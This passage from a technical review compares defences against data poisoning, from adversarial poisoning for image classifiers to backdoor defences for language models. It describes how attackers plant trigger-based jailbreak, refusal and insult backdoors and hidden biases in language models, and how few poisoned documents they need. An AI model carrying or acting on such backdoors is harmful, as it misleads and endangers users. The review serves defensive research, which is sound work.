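and it makes the model less sensitive to small details, including those that an attacker has planted. The paper includes a proof that the penalty weakens the influence of poisons but also reduces the model's ability to fit its data. In the experiments, longer training and augmentation made up for much of that loss. The paper describes the resulting networks as the first that are immune to data poisoning. Experiments can support that description only for the attacks they include, and the proved trade-off suggests that a model trained this way would also be slower to learn rare but genuine details.

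## Training the model on simulated poison

Unlike random noise and data augmentation, which alter training images without regard to what an attacker might do, some defences imitate the attacker by making poisons during training and teaching the model to answer correctly despite them. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) introduced one such defence, which they called adversarial poisoning, in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*. In their survey, Cinà and colleagues cite this work and the work on gradient shaping by Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues as examples of defences that handle indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks.

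### From altered inputs to altered training data

Adversarial poisoning extends adversarial training, which protects against attacks on a finished model. In these test-time attacks, the attacker leaves the training data alone and makes a faint change to an input, such as a photograph of a dog, so that the model misclassifies it. The defender prepares by making the most harmful changes they can find to the training images, then training on them with the correct labels. In symbols:

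min over θ of E[ max over Δ in S of ℓ(θ; x + Δ, y) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, ℓ is the loss on one example, x is an image, y is its label and Δ is the change. S is the set of changes the defender prepares for, and E is the average over the training data.

A test-time attacker alters the image that the model will get wrong. A poisoner alters one image, x_p, to make the model wrong about another, x_t. The simulated attack therefore needs two images:

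min over θ of E[ ℓ(θ; x_p + Δ_p, y_p) + ℓ(θ; x_t + Δ_t, y_t) ]

where Δ_p and Δ_t are the changes in S that minimise L_attack(x_p + Δ_p, x_t + Δ_t, θ)

L_attack is the quantity that the simulated attack minimises. For gradient matching, it is smallest when the poison's gradient points the same way as the gradient of the mislabelled target. Δ_t is zero because the attacker does not alter the target. For a simple backdoor, the changes to the poison and the target are the same random patch, so there is nothing to optimise.

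Geiping and colleagues point out that some strong augmentations are special cases of this scheme. If the simulated attack pastes a plain grey patch on both images, the defence becomes cutout, which blanks out part of an image. If it overlays a faint copy of the target on the poison, the defence becomes mixup, which blends two images. These augmentations imitate weak attacks, which may be why strong augmentation did little against Sleeper Agent.

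### One training step

When the defender simulates gradient matching, each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of training images, 128 in these experiments.
2. Put each image in the poison group with probability s, and otherwise in the target group.
3. Find the most common label in the poison group, and treat it as the wrong answer that the attacker wants for the targets.
4. Make faint changes to the images in the poison group, so that their gradient resembles the gradient the targets would give with that wrong label.
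5. Put the two groups back together with their original labels, and update the model's weights.

Suppose the most common label in the poison group is "parrot". The altered images push the model towards labelling the targets as parrots, but the same batch also contains the targets with their correct labels. The update therefore favours weights for which the faint changes have little effect. The defender does not need any data known to be clean, or to know which input the real attacker has chosen.

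The simulation has to be quick because it runs at every step. A real attacker might adjust the poisons 250 times, whereas the defender does so five times. The defender has the advantage of access to the model's current weights, while the attacker has to work with a stand-in model. The choice of label in step 3 also matters, because if each target received a random wrong label, the targets' gradients would mostly cancel out and leave the simulated attacker little to match.

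### How much of each batch to poison

The parameter s sets the average share of each batch that the defender turns into poison. At s = 0.75, a batch of 128 contains about 96 simulated poisons and 32 targets. A higher value gives more protection but lowers accuracy. The table shows this for two attacks, listing attack success and then clean accuracy. The Bullseye Polytope results come from Geiping and colleagues, and the gradient matching results come from a re-test by Yang and colleagues, who developed EPIC.

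| s | Bullseye Polytope, last layer only | Gradient matching, from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100%, 92.0% | 90%, 92.0% |
| 0.25 | 90%, 91.2% | 35%, 91.2% |
| 0.5 | 70%, 89.8% | 10%, 90.6% |
| 0.75 | 10%, 88.6% | 0%, 88.0% |

Only the highest setting of s worked well when the victim trained just the last layer, so the main tests used s = 0.75 for targeted attacks, though they used 0.5 for backdoors. Geiping and colleagues say the results needed no change of settings, but a defender who did not know the attacker's goal would have to pick one value.

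### Results against nine attacks

The main tests used CIFAR-10, usually with 20 trials per attack. Targeted attackers poisoned 1% of the training images, and backdoor attackers generally poisoned 5%. In each case the defender simulated the same kind of attack that the attacker used.

| Attack | What the victim trains | Attack success, without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | Whole network, from scratch | 90% → 0% |
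| MetaPoison | Whole network, from scratch | 64% → 11% |
| Patch trigger | Whole network, from scratch | 87% → 13% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Whole network, from a pretrained start | 75% → 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer only | 100% → 10% |
| Gradient matching, adapted to small models | Last layer only | 95% → 0% |
| Feature collision | Last layer only | 100% → 15% |
| Hidden trigger backdoor | Last layer only | 56% → 25% |
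| Convex Polytope | Last layer only | 90% → 40% |

The defence usually lowered clean accuracy by three to five percentage points. Accuracy fell from 92.0% to 88.3% under gradient matching from scratch, from 91.9% to 88.5% when the victim fine-tuned the whole network under Bullseye Polytope, and from 86.1% to 81.3% under MetaPoison. It did not fall under the hidden trigger attack.

Most of these attackers knew about the defence. Geiping and colleagues found that the attacker's best response was to train a stand-in model with the same defence and compute the poisons on that. They also tried running the defence while the attacker was optimising the poisons, but this made the optimisation too hard and weakened the attack. When the victim started from a pretrained network, the attacker knew its exact weights. MetaPoison is an exception. The researchers downloaded poisons that others had computed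 against ordinary networks, so the drop to 11% is weaker evidence of how the defence performs against an informed attacker.

To see why the defence works, the researchers plotted the features of 500 Bullseye Polytope poisons. In an undefended model, the poisons surrounded the target and pulled it into their class. In the defended model, the poisons no longer clustered around the target, and the model classified those that did come close as members of the target's class, despite their labels. In the dog and parrot example, the model would treat a poison that resembles the dog in feature space as a mislabelled dog.

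Some of this protection remains when the defence is used only in pretraining. In one test, the researchers pretrained a network with the defence, then retrained its last layer on poisoned data without it. The Bullseye Polytope attack succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 10% when the defence was used in both stages and 100% when it was not used at all. Like pretraining with DP-SGD, this gives some protection to users who take no precautions.

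### Comparison with other defences

Two filters did better than adversarial poisoning against Bullseye Polytope when only the last layer was trained. Spectral signatures and activation clustering both stopped every attack, with accuracy of 92.1% and 91.3% respectively, while adversarial poisoning left 10% attack success and 88.6% accuracy. Geiping and colleagues note that this attack suits filters, because many poisons are grouped around one target, and that they told the filters the exact number of poisons. However, only spectral signatures and the nearest-neighbour label check used that number, and activation clustering did well without it.

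In the same test, DP-SGD left attack success between 85% and 100%, whereas Hong, Carlini and Kurakin later measured 7%. The results probably differ because the two groups clipped gradients differently. Geiping and colleagues clipped the gradient of the whole batch, which does not limit how much any one example contributes to it, so their result is not a fair test of ordinary DP-SGD.

Adversarial poisoning did better against gradient matching with training from scratch. Yang and colleagues compared several defences on poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, using fainter poisons than in the main tests above and 40 passes through the data:

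| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 92.5% | 15 min |
| Nearest-neighbour label check | 21% | 91.9% | 2 h 25 min |
| Spectral signatures | 17% | 90.1% | 40 min |
| Activation clustering | 9% | 84.2% | 31 min |
| DP-SGD | 2% | 70.3% | 16 min |
| EPIC, 10% representatives | 2.7% | 90.9% | 22 min |
| Adversarial poisoning, s = 0.25 | 4% | 91.5% | 1 h 53 min |
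| Adversarial poisoning, s = 0.5 | 1% | 90.7% | 2 h 2 min |
| Adversarial poisoning, s = 0.75 | 0% | 88.0% | 2 h 26 min |

Yang and colleagues, who developed the competing method EPIC, reported these figures, which still show adversarial poisoning level with EPIC on protection and accuracy. They acknowledge this, and object to adversarial poisoning mainly because of the time it takes.

Ordinary adversarial training also gives some protection against poisoning, but it lowers accuracy more. Geiping and colleagues found that it reduced Bullseye Polytope's success rate to 5%, with 77.8% accuracy. However, *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024), a version of the work by Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, gives a 96% success rate for the same attack, with 90.3% accuracy.

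The attacker could change each colour value by up to 16 levels, but the defender trained against changes of up to 8 levels in the first experiment and up to 4 in the second. Geiping and colleagues observed that a poisoner can overcome adversarial training when the defender prepares for smaller changes than the attacker makes. Adversarial poisoning also requires the defender to set a limit on the changes before knowing what the attacker has done.

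### Does simulating one attack protect against others?

Because a defender does not know which attack to simulate, Geiping and colleagues propose simulating one strong attack and relying on the protection to carry over to others. This idea is well founded for test-time attacks, because the inner maximum in adversarial training is taken over every change in S. If the defender finds that maximum, no other attack within S can raise the loss further.

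Simulated poisoning has no such guarantee. The defender chooses poisons that minimise one attack's objective, and these may work poorly for an attack with a different objective. The simulation also covers a single batch, whereas real poisons affect the model throughout training. Whether the protection carries over therefore has to be tested experimentally.

In the main experiment on this question, the defender simulated only gradient matching, with s = 0.75, and the victim trained only the last layer. The table compares the results with those from simulating the same attack as the real one:

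| Real attack | Success with no defence | Success when simulating the same attack | Success when simulating gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 100% | 15% | 16% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 100% | 10% | 5% |
| Gradient matching, adapted to small models | 95% | 0% | 7% |
| Hidden trigger backdoor | 56% | 25% | 3% |

Clean accuracy was about 88% against all four attacks when the defender simulated gradient matching. In two other settings, the results were similar whichever attack the defender simulated. MetaPoison succeeded 10% of the time in either case. Bullseye Polytope on a fully fine-tuned network succeeded 8% of the time when the defender simulated gradient matching and 0% when the defender simulated Bullseye Polytope itself. Each targeted attack had 20 trials or fewer, so these small differences mean little.

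The protection carried over among these attacks, but the experiment does not show that a defence against a strong attack covers weaker ones in general. Gradient matching was not the strongest attack when the victim trained only the last layer, because feature collision and Bullseye Polytope both succeeded more often without a defence. The large improvement against the hidden trigger backdoor may also be due to the difference in s, which was 0.5 in one column and 0.75 in the other.

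The four attacks are also closely related. Each makes faint, computed changes to correctly labelled images so that they resemble a target or a trigger in the network's features or gradients. A model that ignores such changes should resist all four. The experiment did not include attacks that use a visible patch, which work differently.

In the main tests, the attacker's trigger was a patch of 4 by 4 pixels. The defender simulated the same kind of attack by pasting rectangles of random noise, with sides of 3 to 12 pixels, at random positions on the training images. Geiping and colleagues also tried to strengthen the simulation by using gradient matching to optimise the patch's contents, but this protected the model less well than random noise.

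*Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* raises the same concern, that the model could overfit the simulated attack and stay vulnerable to others. Its experiments do not settle this, because they include only ordinary adversarial training. Liu and colleagues, who designed Friendly Noise, go further and call the method attack-specific. The results in the table count against that description, at least for attacks that use faint changes.

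### Attacks left out of the tests

The survey by Cinà and colleagues overstates the range of attack goals that adversarial poisoning covers. Geiping and colleagues write that they focus on targeted and backdoor attacks, and they did not test an indiscriminate one. The survey's own tables list their work only under those two goals. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues did not test a backdoor attack, so neither of the survey's two examples covers all three goals.

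The experiments also did not test attacks that change labels, such as random label flipping or the original form of BadNets. In every experiment, the attacker poisoned images that already belonged to the class they wanted the model to predict. Even the patch attacker stamped 2,500 images from that class, half the class, and left their labels unchanged.

The method is unlikely to cover indiscriminate attacks unless the defender simulates those too. The defender uses gradient matching to simulate poisons that push the model towards one wrong answer on a few targets. An attack that flips labels across the whole dataset has no specific targets and leaves the images unchanged.

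### Cost and loss of accuracy

The simulation makes training much slower. On Geiping and colleagues' hardware, training from scratch on CIFAR-10 took 16 minutes without the defence and 4 hours 14 minutes with it. Fine-tuning the whole network took 17 minutes without the defence, an hour with simulated Bullseye Polytope, and over four hours with simulated gradient matching. A defender who wants a single simulation for several attacks may therefore have to use a slow one.

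Yang and colleagues measured a smaller slowdown, of about eight to ten times, on different hardware. They also tested the defence on Tiny ImageNet, with Bullseye Polytope and training from scratch:

| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 61.8% | 1 hour |
| Adversarial poisoning, s = 0.5 | 0% | 53.5% | 7 hours |
| EPIC, 20% representatives | 0% | 57.5% | 1 hour |

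The eight-point loss is more than twice the loss on CIFAR-10 at s = 0.5, so the method may reduce accuracy more on harder tasks, although there were only ten trials.

Yang and colleagues ran adversarial poisoning on CIFAR-10 for only 40 passes through the data, because the usual 200 would have taken too long. When they trained an undefended model for 200 passes, the success rate of the gradient matching attack rose from 25% to 45%. They warn that a defence that works in a short run may fail in a longer one.

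Liu and colleagues also list adversarial poisoning among defences that fail against larger numbers of poisons. They say filters fail because removing many examples harms the model and because filters rely on poisons being few. This reasoning does not apply directly to adversarial poisoning, which keeps every example.

### Simulating flipped labels

Later work has extended the idea of simulated poison to label flipping and, in the form of defensive backdoors, to language models. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, describe a defence called FLORAL for support vector machines. In these classifiers, a few training examples determine the boundary between the classes, and each example i has a number λ_i that measures its influence. Each round of FLORAL has three steps:

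1. Rank the training examples by λ_i and take the B most influential ones.
2. Flip the labels of k of these, chosen at random. In the experiments, B was twice k.
3. Adjust the model slightly to fit the data with the flipped labels, then return to step 1 with the new values of λ_i.

Bal and colleagues considered following the formula for ordinary adversarial training by flipping the labels that would raise the loss most. They rejected this because it would pick examples far from the decision boundary, where flipped labels are easy to recognise and support vector machines already tolerate them fairly well. The most damaging poisons are the examples that determine the boundary, even if they do not have the highest loss. Here too, the reasoning behind test-time defences does not carry over to poisoning.

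Bal and colleagues tested FLORAL on Moon, an artificial dataset of 2,000 points in two crescent-shaped classes. With 25% of the labels flipped, FLORAL finished training with 76.8% accuracy, compared with 71.7% for an ordinary support vector machine. A neural network scored 65.5% with ordinary adversarial training and 64.7% without it. They conclude that ordinary adversarial training does not protect adequately against flipped labels, but with 20% flipped it raised the network's accuracy from 78.7% to 85.3%, compared with 86.5% for FLORAL.

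On IMDB film reviews, FLORAL's gain came mostly from the type of classifier. With 40% of the labels flipped, the language model RoBERTa was 77.2% accurate. FLORAL, trained on RoBERTa's features, scored 86.4%, but an ordinary support vector machine trained on the same features scored about 85.8%. Training against the simulated attack therefore added less than one percentage point.

FLORAL also outperformed its competitors against three label-flipping attacks designed by other researchers. Bal and colleagues proved that training settles at a stable solution if it starts close enough to one, but the proof does not guarantee any level of accuracy. They caution that results may differ for other kinds of attack. FLORAL simulates only changed labels, so its results do not extend to attacks that use triggers or altered images.

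Indiscriminate attacks that faintly alter the images remain a separate problem. Other researchers proposed ordinary adversarial training against them in 2021, but *ECLIPSE* (2024) reports that adaptive attacks soon defeated that defence.

For poisons that rely on faint changes, cleaning the images before training now seems to offer a better trade-off than training on simulated poison. *PUREVQ-GAN* includes results for PureGen, which uses an image generator to remove such changes. The diffusion version of PureGen kept attack success below 2% against gradient matching, Narcissus and Bullseye Polytope, with clean accuracy of about 91%. It does not need to simulate any attack, but it takes hundreds of refinement steps to clean the images.

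## Defences for language models: planted backdoors and rewritten data

In adversarial poisoning for images, the defender simulates an attacker who wants the model to give one wrong label from a fixed list. A language model writes free text, so an attacker can aim for almost any behaviour, such as insults, refusals, wrong answers or help with something dangerous. Free text also makes the attack's success harder to measure. Researchers can simply count how often an image classifier labels a stickered dog "parrot", but they have to judge whether a written answer is a refusal or an insult. They usually do this by searching for keywords or asking another language model.

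Attackers cannot change a word imperceptibly, as they can a pixel, so they use rare words, fixed sentences, topics, sentence structures or writing styles as text triggers. They also have more places to put them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) lists pre-training, instruction tuning, training on human feedback and the examples in a prompt. Attackers can also poison the databases that some models consult when they answer.

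### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Pre-training text comes largely from the public web, and there is too much of it to check by hand. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of this text, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

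The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with proportionally more text for larger models. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data to make the model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. They measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a working backdoor.

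The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but did not work with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with another backdoor, which made a partly trained model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, with a backdoor that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

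This is a problem for filters that work best when poisons are common. Under Tran and colleagues' condition for spectral signatures, poisons that made up 0.00016% of the examples would need a gap of about 1,900σ, compared with 8σ at 10%. Partial filtering might still help, because an attack with 100 documents failed, and removing 60% of 250 poisons would leave only 100. But it is not hard to produce 1,000 web pages, and if an attacker planted that many, the filter would have to find 90% of them to leave 100.

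Anthropic says the result applies to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that usually follows pre-training, and they call earlier evidence on this inconclusive. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisons were spread through the data. The leading models of 2026 are also much larger than 13 billion parameters.

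### The attacker's goal matters

Whether a defence for a language model works against a given trigger can depend on the attacker's goal. The clearest evidence comes from *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of eight attacks. Five of them poison the training data, and their triggers are a rare word, a topic, a mention of the year, and two combinations of several triggers.

The researchers tried defences on Llama-2-7B-Chat against two goals. A refusal backdoor makes the model turn down ordinary requests, and a jailbreak backdoor makes it comply with harmful ones. Two of the defences need explaining. CleanGen checks the model's words as it generates them and replaces those whose probabilities look suspicious. CROW fine-tunes the model so that neighbouring layers respond consistently even when the input is slightly disturbed. The table gives average attack success over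 the five attacks:

| Defence | Refusal backdoors | Jailbreak backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 38% | 84% |
| Storing the weights less precisely | 82% | 83% |
| Pruning | 27% | 86% |
| Changing how the model samples words | 18% | 84% |
| CROW | 5% | 86% |
| CleanGen | 0.1% | 42% |

The 96% in the first row is probably a mistake. The five figures behind it are identical to those the benchmark reports elsewhere for attacks with a different goal, misclassifying a text's sentiment. For jailbreak backdoors on the same model, the average in the main results is 84%. If that is the right baseline, every defence except CleanGen had almost no effect.

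Li, Huang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can itself weaken a model's safety training, which would make jailbreaking easier. They also found that the poisoned models complied with 33% of harmful requests even without a trigger, compared with 21% for the original model. The poison had therefore made the models less safe in general, and breaking the link between the trigger and the harmful behaviour would not repair that.

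### Merging the attacker's backdoor with the defender's

In some newer defences, the defender plants their own backdoor in the model. The defender does not know the attacker's trigger, but can train the model to ignore a trigger they chose themselves. If the two backdoors rely on some of the same parts of the model, removing the defender's may also disable the attacker's.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, introduced a defence of this kind called MB-Defense. It protects instruction tuning:

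1. Choose four short letter combinations as defensive triggers, and pair each with a fixed string of random words.
2. Replace 1% of the training data with examples of each pair, or 4% in total, and train the model as usual. Any poisons from an attacker are still in the data.
3. Take 128 examples that someone has checked by hand, and make copies that contain the defensive triggers.
4. Train the model further on these, so that it gives the correct answer despite the trigger.

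Step 2 is meant to merge the backdoors, so that the model treats the attacker's trigger and the defender's as instances of one pattern. Step 4 then breaks the merged pattern. Write x for an instruction, y for its correct answer, x_d for the instruction with a defensive trigger and y_d for the random words. The training loss in step 4 is

CE(x, y) − λ · log σ( π(y | x_d) / π(y_d | x_d) )

where π is the probability that the model gives to an answer, σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and λ is 0.1. The first term, the ordinary cross-entropy loss, preserves the model's ability to follow instructions. The second rewards it for preferring the correct answer to the random words when the trigger is present.

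Kim and Lee tested four kinds of attacker's trigger with two goals, insulting the user and refusing to answer. They used 52,000 training examples and poisoned 20% of them. GPT-4o judged the answers to 218 test instructions. The table shows attack success without and with the defence on the two larger of their four models:

| Attacker's trigger | Llama2-7B, insults | Llama2-7B, refusals | Qwen3-8B, insults | Qwen3-8B, refusals |
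|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 83.5% → 0.9% | 87.6% → 1.8% | 48.6% → 0.5% | 42.2% → 0% |
| Fixed sentence | 96.3% → 0.5% | 86.7% → 3.7% | 82.1% → 0% | 85.8% → 0.9% |
| Sentence structure | 96.3% → 0% | 87.2% → 1.8% | 87.6% → 0% | 88.5% → 1.8% |
| Writing style | 83.5% → 0% | 87.0% → 2.3% | 60.6% → 0% | 35.8% → 0.5% |

Fine-tuning on the same 128 clean examples without planting a backdoor was much less effective. On Llama2-7B, it stopped only the insult backdoor triggered by writing style. The other three still had success rates of 80% or more.

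The defence made the models somewhat less useful. The defended Llama2-7B followed between 48% and 55% of ordinary instructions correctly, compared with 58% for a model trained on clean data. For Qwen3-8B, the range was 77% to 89%, compared with 90%. Three of the four Qwen3-8B figures are the same for insults and refusals to three decimal places. That would be a surprising coincidence for separately trained models, so these figures may contain an error.

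The results depended heavily on the number of defensive triggers. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, two or four triggers kept the success rate of every insult backdoor below 2%. With one trigger, the sentence-structure backdoor still succeeded 99% of the time. With six, all four backdoors still worked, succeeding between 39% and 97% of the time. Kim and Lee suggest that too many triggers teach the model to respond oddly to any odd pattern, which makes it more sensitive to the attacker's trigger as well. A defender who does not know the attacker's trigger has no direct way to check whether they have planted too many of their own.

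The defence also depends on the choice of responses. When Kim and Lee replaced the random words with ordinary sentences, the defence failed against some triggers and the model became less accurate. They think suppressing ordinary sentences also suppresses features the model needs for normal answers.

The evidence that the backdoors merge is mixed. Kim and Lee measured how each trigger shifts the model's internal activations. On average, the attacker's and defender's shifts overlapped by 25% for insults and 37% for refusals, compared with at most about 0.1% for random directions. But for insult backdoors triggered by a rare word or fixed sentence, a harmless replacement overlapped with the attacker's shift slightly more than the defensive trigger did. The overlap is therefore better evidence of merging for triggers based on sentence structure and style than for inserted text.

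All these attacks used more than 10,000 poisoned examples. Kim and Lee chose a 20% poisoning rate partly because most of the attacks were weak at 10%. Souly and colleagues, however, planted working backdoors with a few hundred documents, and it is unclear whether the defensive triggers would merge with a backdoor learned from so few examples. Kim and Lee also left open what would happen with several attackers at once.

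### Planting a backdoor with the same goal

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) also plant and then remove a backdoor, but theirs has the same goal as the attacker's. A jailbreak backdoor has to make the model comply where it would otherwise refuse, whatever the trigger, so two of them might use the same mechanism.

To check this, they measured the average change that a trigger t causes in the activations of one layer:

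c(t) = average over x of [ h(x with t) − h(x) ]

where h(x) is the layer's activations for the prompt x. They compared the changes for pairs of triggers by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. In the middle and later layers, it was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same kind, such as two writing styles, and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different kinds.

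The two triggers might cause similar activation changes because both lead to harmful replies, rather than because they share a mechanism. On the four prompts, out of 99, where the triggers produced clearly different replies, the activation changes were still very similar. A jailbreak that uses no backdoor caused activation changes less similar to those of the triggers, even when its replies closely matched theirs. The first check used only four prompts and the second 16, so both are suggestive rather than conclusive.

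The defence has three steps:

1. Make 200 examples of the behaviour that the attacker is thought to want, with a trigger that the defender has chosen. For a jailbreak, these pair harmful requests with harmful answers, and the defender adds examples of refusals without the trigger.
2. Plant the dummy backdoor, either by mixing these examples into the suspect training data or by fine-tuning a finished model on them.
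3. Fine-tune again on 200 examples in which the model refuses despite the dummy trigger.

The defender can therefore use the method on a downloaded model without seeing its training data. In that setting, jailbreak success before and after the defence was:

| Attacker's trigger | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84% → 1% | 85% → 1% | 78% → 0% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% → 7% | 88% → 3% | 87% → 1% |
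| Sentence structure | 78% → 2% | 75% → 1% | 55% → 0% |

Training a model to refuse harmful requests without first planting a dummy backdoor was much less effective. On Llama-3.1-8B, attacks using the three triggers still succeeded 58%, 88% and 24% of the time after this training, and between 76% and 91% of the time after CROW. The dummy backdoor therefore seems to have a benefit beyond that of extra safety training. Planting it first also worked much better against jailbreaks than any defence in BackdoorLLM.

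Helpfulness, which GPT-4o scored out of ten, barely changed for Llama and Qwen but fell from about 4.6 to 4.1 for Mistral. The procedure took less than nine minutes on one GPU.

The method also worked when the researchers planted all three backdoors in one model. Each backdoor's success rate fell from between 57% and 96% to 4% or less. Many defences for images fail against mixtures of attacks, but the three backdoors in this test had the same goal. The method also removed backdoors from models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and backdoors that made the model insult the user or get mathematics problems wrong. The defence raised Llama's accuracy with the mathematics trigger present from 2% to 70.5%.

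The defence largely failed when the dummy backdoor's goal differed from the attacker's. Iwahana and colleagues tested a dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user, while the attacker wanted a jailbreak. Attack success fell from 80% to 62% on Llama and from 83% to 48% on Qwen, and did not fall on Mistral. A defender therefore has to guess what the attacker wants. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummy backdoors with different goals, but they did not test this, and the number of possible goals is practically unlimited.

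This failure seems to conflict with MB-Defense's result on random words, which have nothing to do with insults or refusals. The difference may be that Kim and Lee did not test jailbreaks. In their experiments, the insults, refusals and random words were all abnormal answers to ordinary requests. A jailbreak has to overcome the model's safety training, which a backdoor that produces random words may not involve. Running MB-Defense against a jailbreak would test this explanation.

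Iwahana and colleagues ran each experiment once, used 99 test prompts for jailbreaks, and detected refusals by searching for keywords. They did not test an adaptive attack, but they acknowledge that an attacker might design a backdoor whose activation changes do not resemble those of the dummy.

### Rewriting the training data

Planted backdoors leave the poisons in the training data. Another approach is to have a language model rewrite every example before training, so that the defender does not need to identify the poisons. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, call their version open-book benign rewriting:

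1. Represent each training example as a list of numbers, using a pretrained network.
2. Find the three most similar examples in a separate collection of harmless text.
3. Give these to a language model along with the original example, and instruct it to rephrase the original without any harmful content.
4. Train on the rewritten examples.

Halloran and Bhatt prove that the retrieved examples make a harmless result more likely. They treat the rewriter as choosing between a harmless state B and a malicious state M. By Bayes' theorem, retrieving the examples b changes the odds to

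P(B | b, x) / P(M | b, x) = [ P(b | B) / P(b | M) ] · [ P(B | x) / P(M | x) ]

where x is the original example together with the instruction. The first ratio on the right is greater than 1 if harmless examples are more likely in the harmless state, which the proof takes for granted. The result does not say how much greater it is, and a real language model may not follow this idealised reasoning. How much the examples help is therefore a question for experiments.

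The main experiments used the five data-poisoning attacks from BackdoorLLM, with jailbreaks as the goal. Half of the 800 training examples were poisons. The table gives average attack success over all five attacks and four Llama and Qwen models:

| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 74.6% |
| CROW | 68.6% |
| CleanGen | 49.0% |
| Plain paraphrasing | 41.0% |
| Rewriting for safety, without retrieved examples | 40.2% |
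| Rewriting for safety, with retrieved examples | 30.7% |

Most of the improvement came from a bare instruction to paraphrase, which reduced attack success by 34 percentage points. Adding the retrieved examples and safety instructions reduced it by another ten. With the full method, attack success was 16.5% on Qwen-2.5-7B and 44.6% on Llama-3.1-8B. Those rates are far higher than the ones Iwahana and colleagues achieved with a dummy backdoor, though the two groups used different attacks and proportions of poisoned data.

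The retrieved examples mattered more against poisons without a trigger. This attack aimed to weaken the model's safety training in general, using a dataset of 5,000 examples in which 2% showed the model complying with harmful requests. It raised the average share of harmful requests that the four models complied with from 13% to 69%. Paraphrasing reduced this to 62%, safety rewriting without retrieved examples to 60%, and safety rewriting with them to 31%. The defences in BackdoorLLM that work by breaking the link with a trigger would not apply here, because this attack has no trigger.

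Rewriting can remove an inserted word or sentence along with the request's harmful meaning, but it also changes every clean example. To test whether this hurts performance, Halloran and Bhatt rewrote LIMA, a small set of instruction-tuning examples, and trained the four models on the rewritten version. Their average scores on seven standard tests stayed the same or rose by up to 2.4 points compared with training on the original text.

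These tests mostly measure general knowledge and reasoning, much of which a model acquires in pre-training, so they would not show everything that rewriting destroys. The rewriter had instructions to be terse and could write at most 256 tokens (word fragments) per example, so longer examples must have lost detail. Rewriting could remove what a developer wanted the model to learn, such as a particular writing style, exact computer code or legal wording.

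Rewriting added less than two minutes to a training and testing run of under five minutes, while CleanGen made the same run take seven times as long. But the dataset was tiny, and Halloran and Bhatt did not try the method on pre-training text.

### Phantom Transfer

Rewriting works best when the harm lies in particular words or in the meaning of an example. In Phantom Transfer, the attack by Draganov and colleagues, the harm lies in neither. The attack uses harmless-looking training examples to give a model a hidden liking for a chosen person, country or religion. Draganov and colleagues tested four targets, including the United Kingdom and Ronald Reagan. They asked each model 50 versions of a question about its favourite country, leader and so on, and counted how often it named the target.

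One of the 11 data-level procedures that the attack survived was only a control that removed examples at random. Some of the others had advantages that no real defender would have. An "informed" filter in the table knew the target and how the attack worked, or had a clean version of the same data for comparison. The figures are for GPT-4.1 mini:

| Procedure applied to the data | Average attack success | Range over the four targets |
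|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% (control) | 60% | 36–78% |
| Word-frequency filter | 63% | 36–84% |
| Word-frequency filter, informed | 61% | 34–84% |
| Language model as judge | 54% | 34–74% |
| Language model as judge, informed | 50% | 32–68% |
| Spectral signatures | 63% | 36–78% |
| Activation clustering | 50% | 30–64% |
| SPECTRE, a refinement of spectral signatures | 58% | 36–82% |
| Isolation forest, an outlier filter | 57% | 32–76% |
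| Classifier trained on real poisons | 32% | 0–56% |
| Paraphrasing every example | 33% | 22–52% |

The word-frequency filters and judges flagged no more than 6% of the poisons for any target, about the same rate at which they flagged clean text. Both basic versions of the filters did work on a standard backdoor dataset with an inserted trigger word, where they removed every poison.

Paraphrasing roughly halved average attack success on GPT-4.1 mini and reduced it from 57% to 39% on GPT-4.1, which is more than the "marginal reductions" Draganov and colleagues describe. But when the target was the United Kingdom, the rate on GPT-4.1 mini rose from 36% to 52%. The classifier stopped the attack for only one target, even though it was trained on actual poisoned data for the same four targets.

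The test was less fair to spectral signatures and activation clustering, because Draganov and colleagues computed the features with a general-purpose network that had not been trained on the poisons. The result shows that the poisons do not stand out in ordinary representations of text, but it does not show whether they would stand out in the poisoned model's own features.

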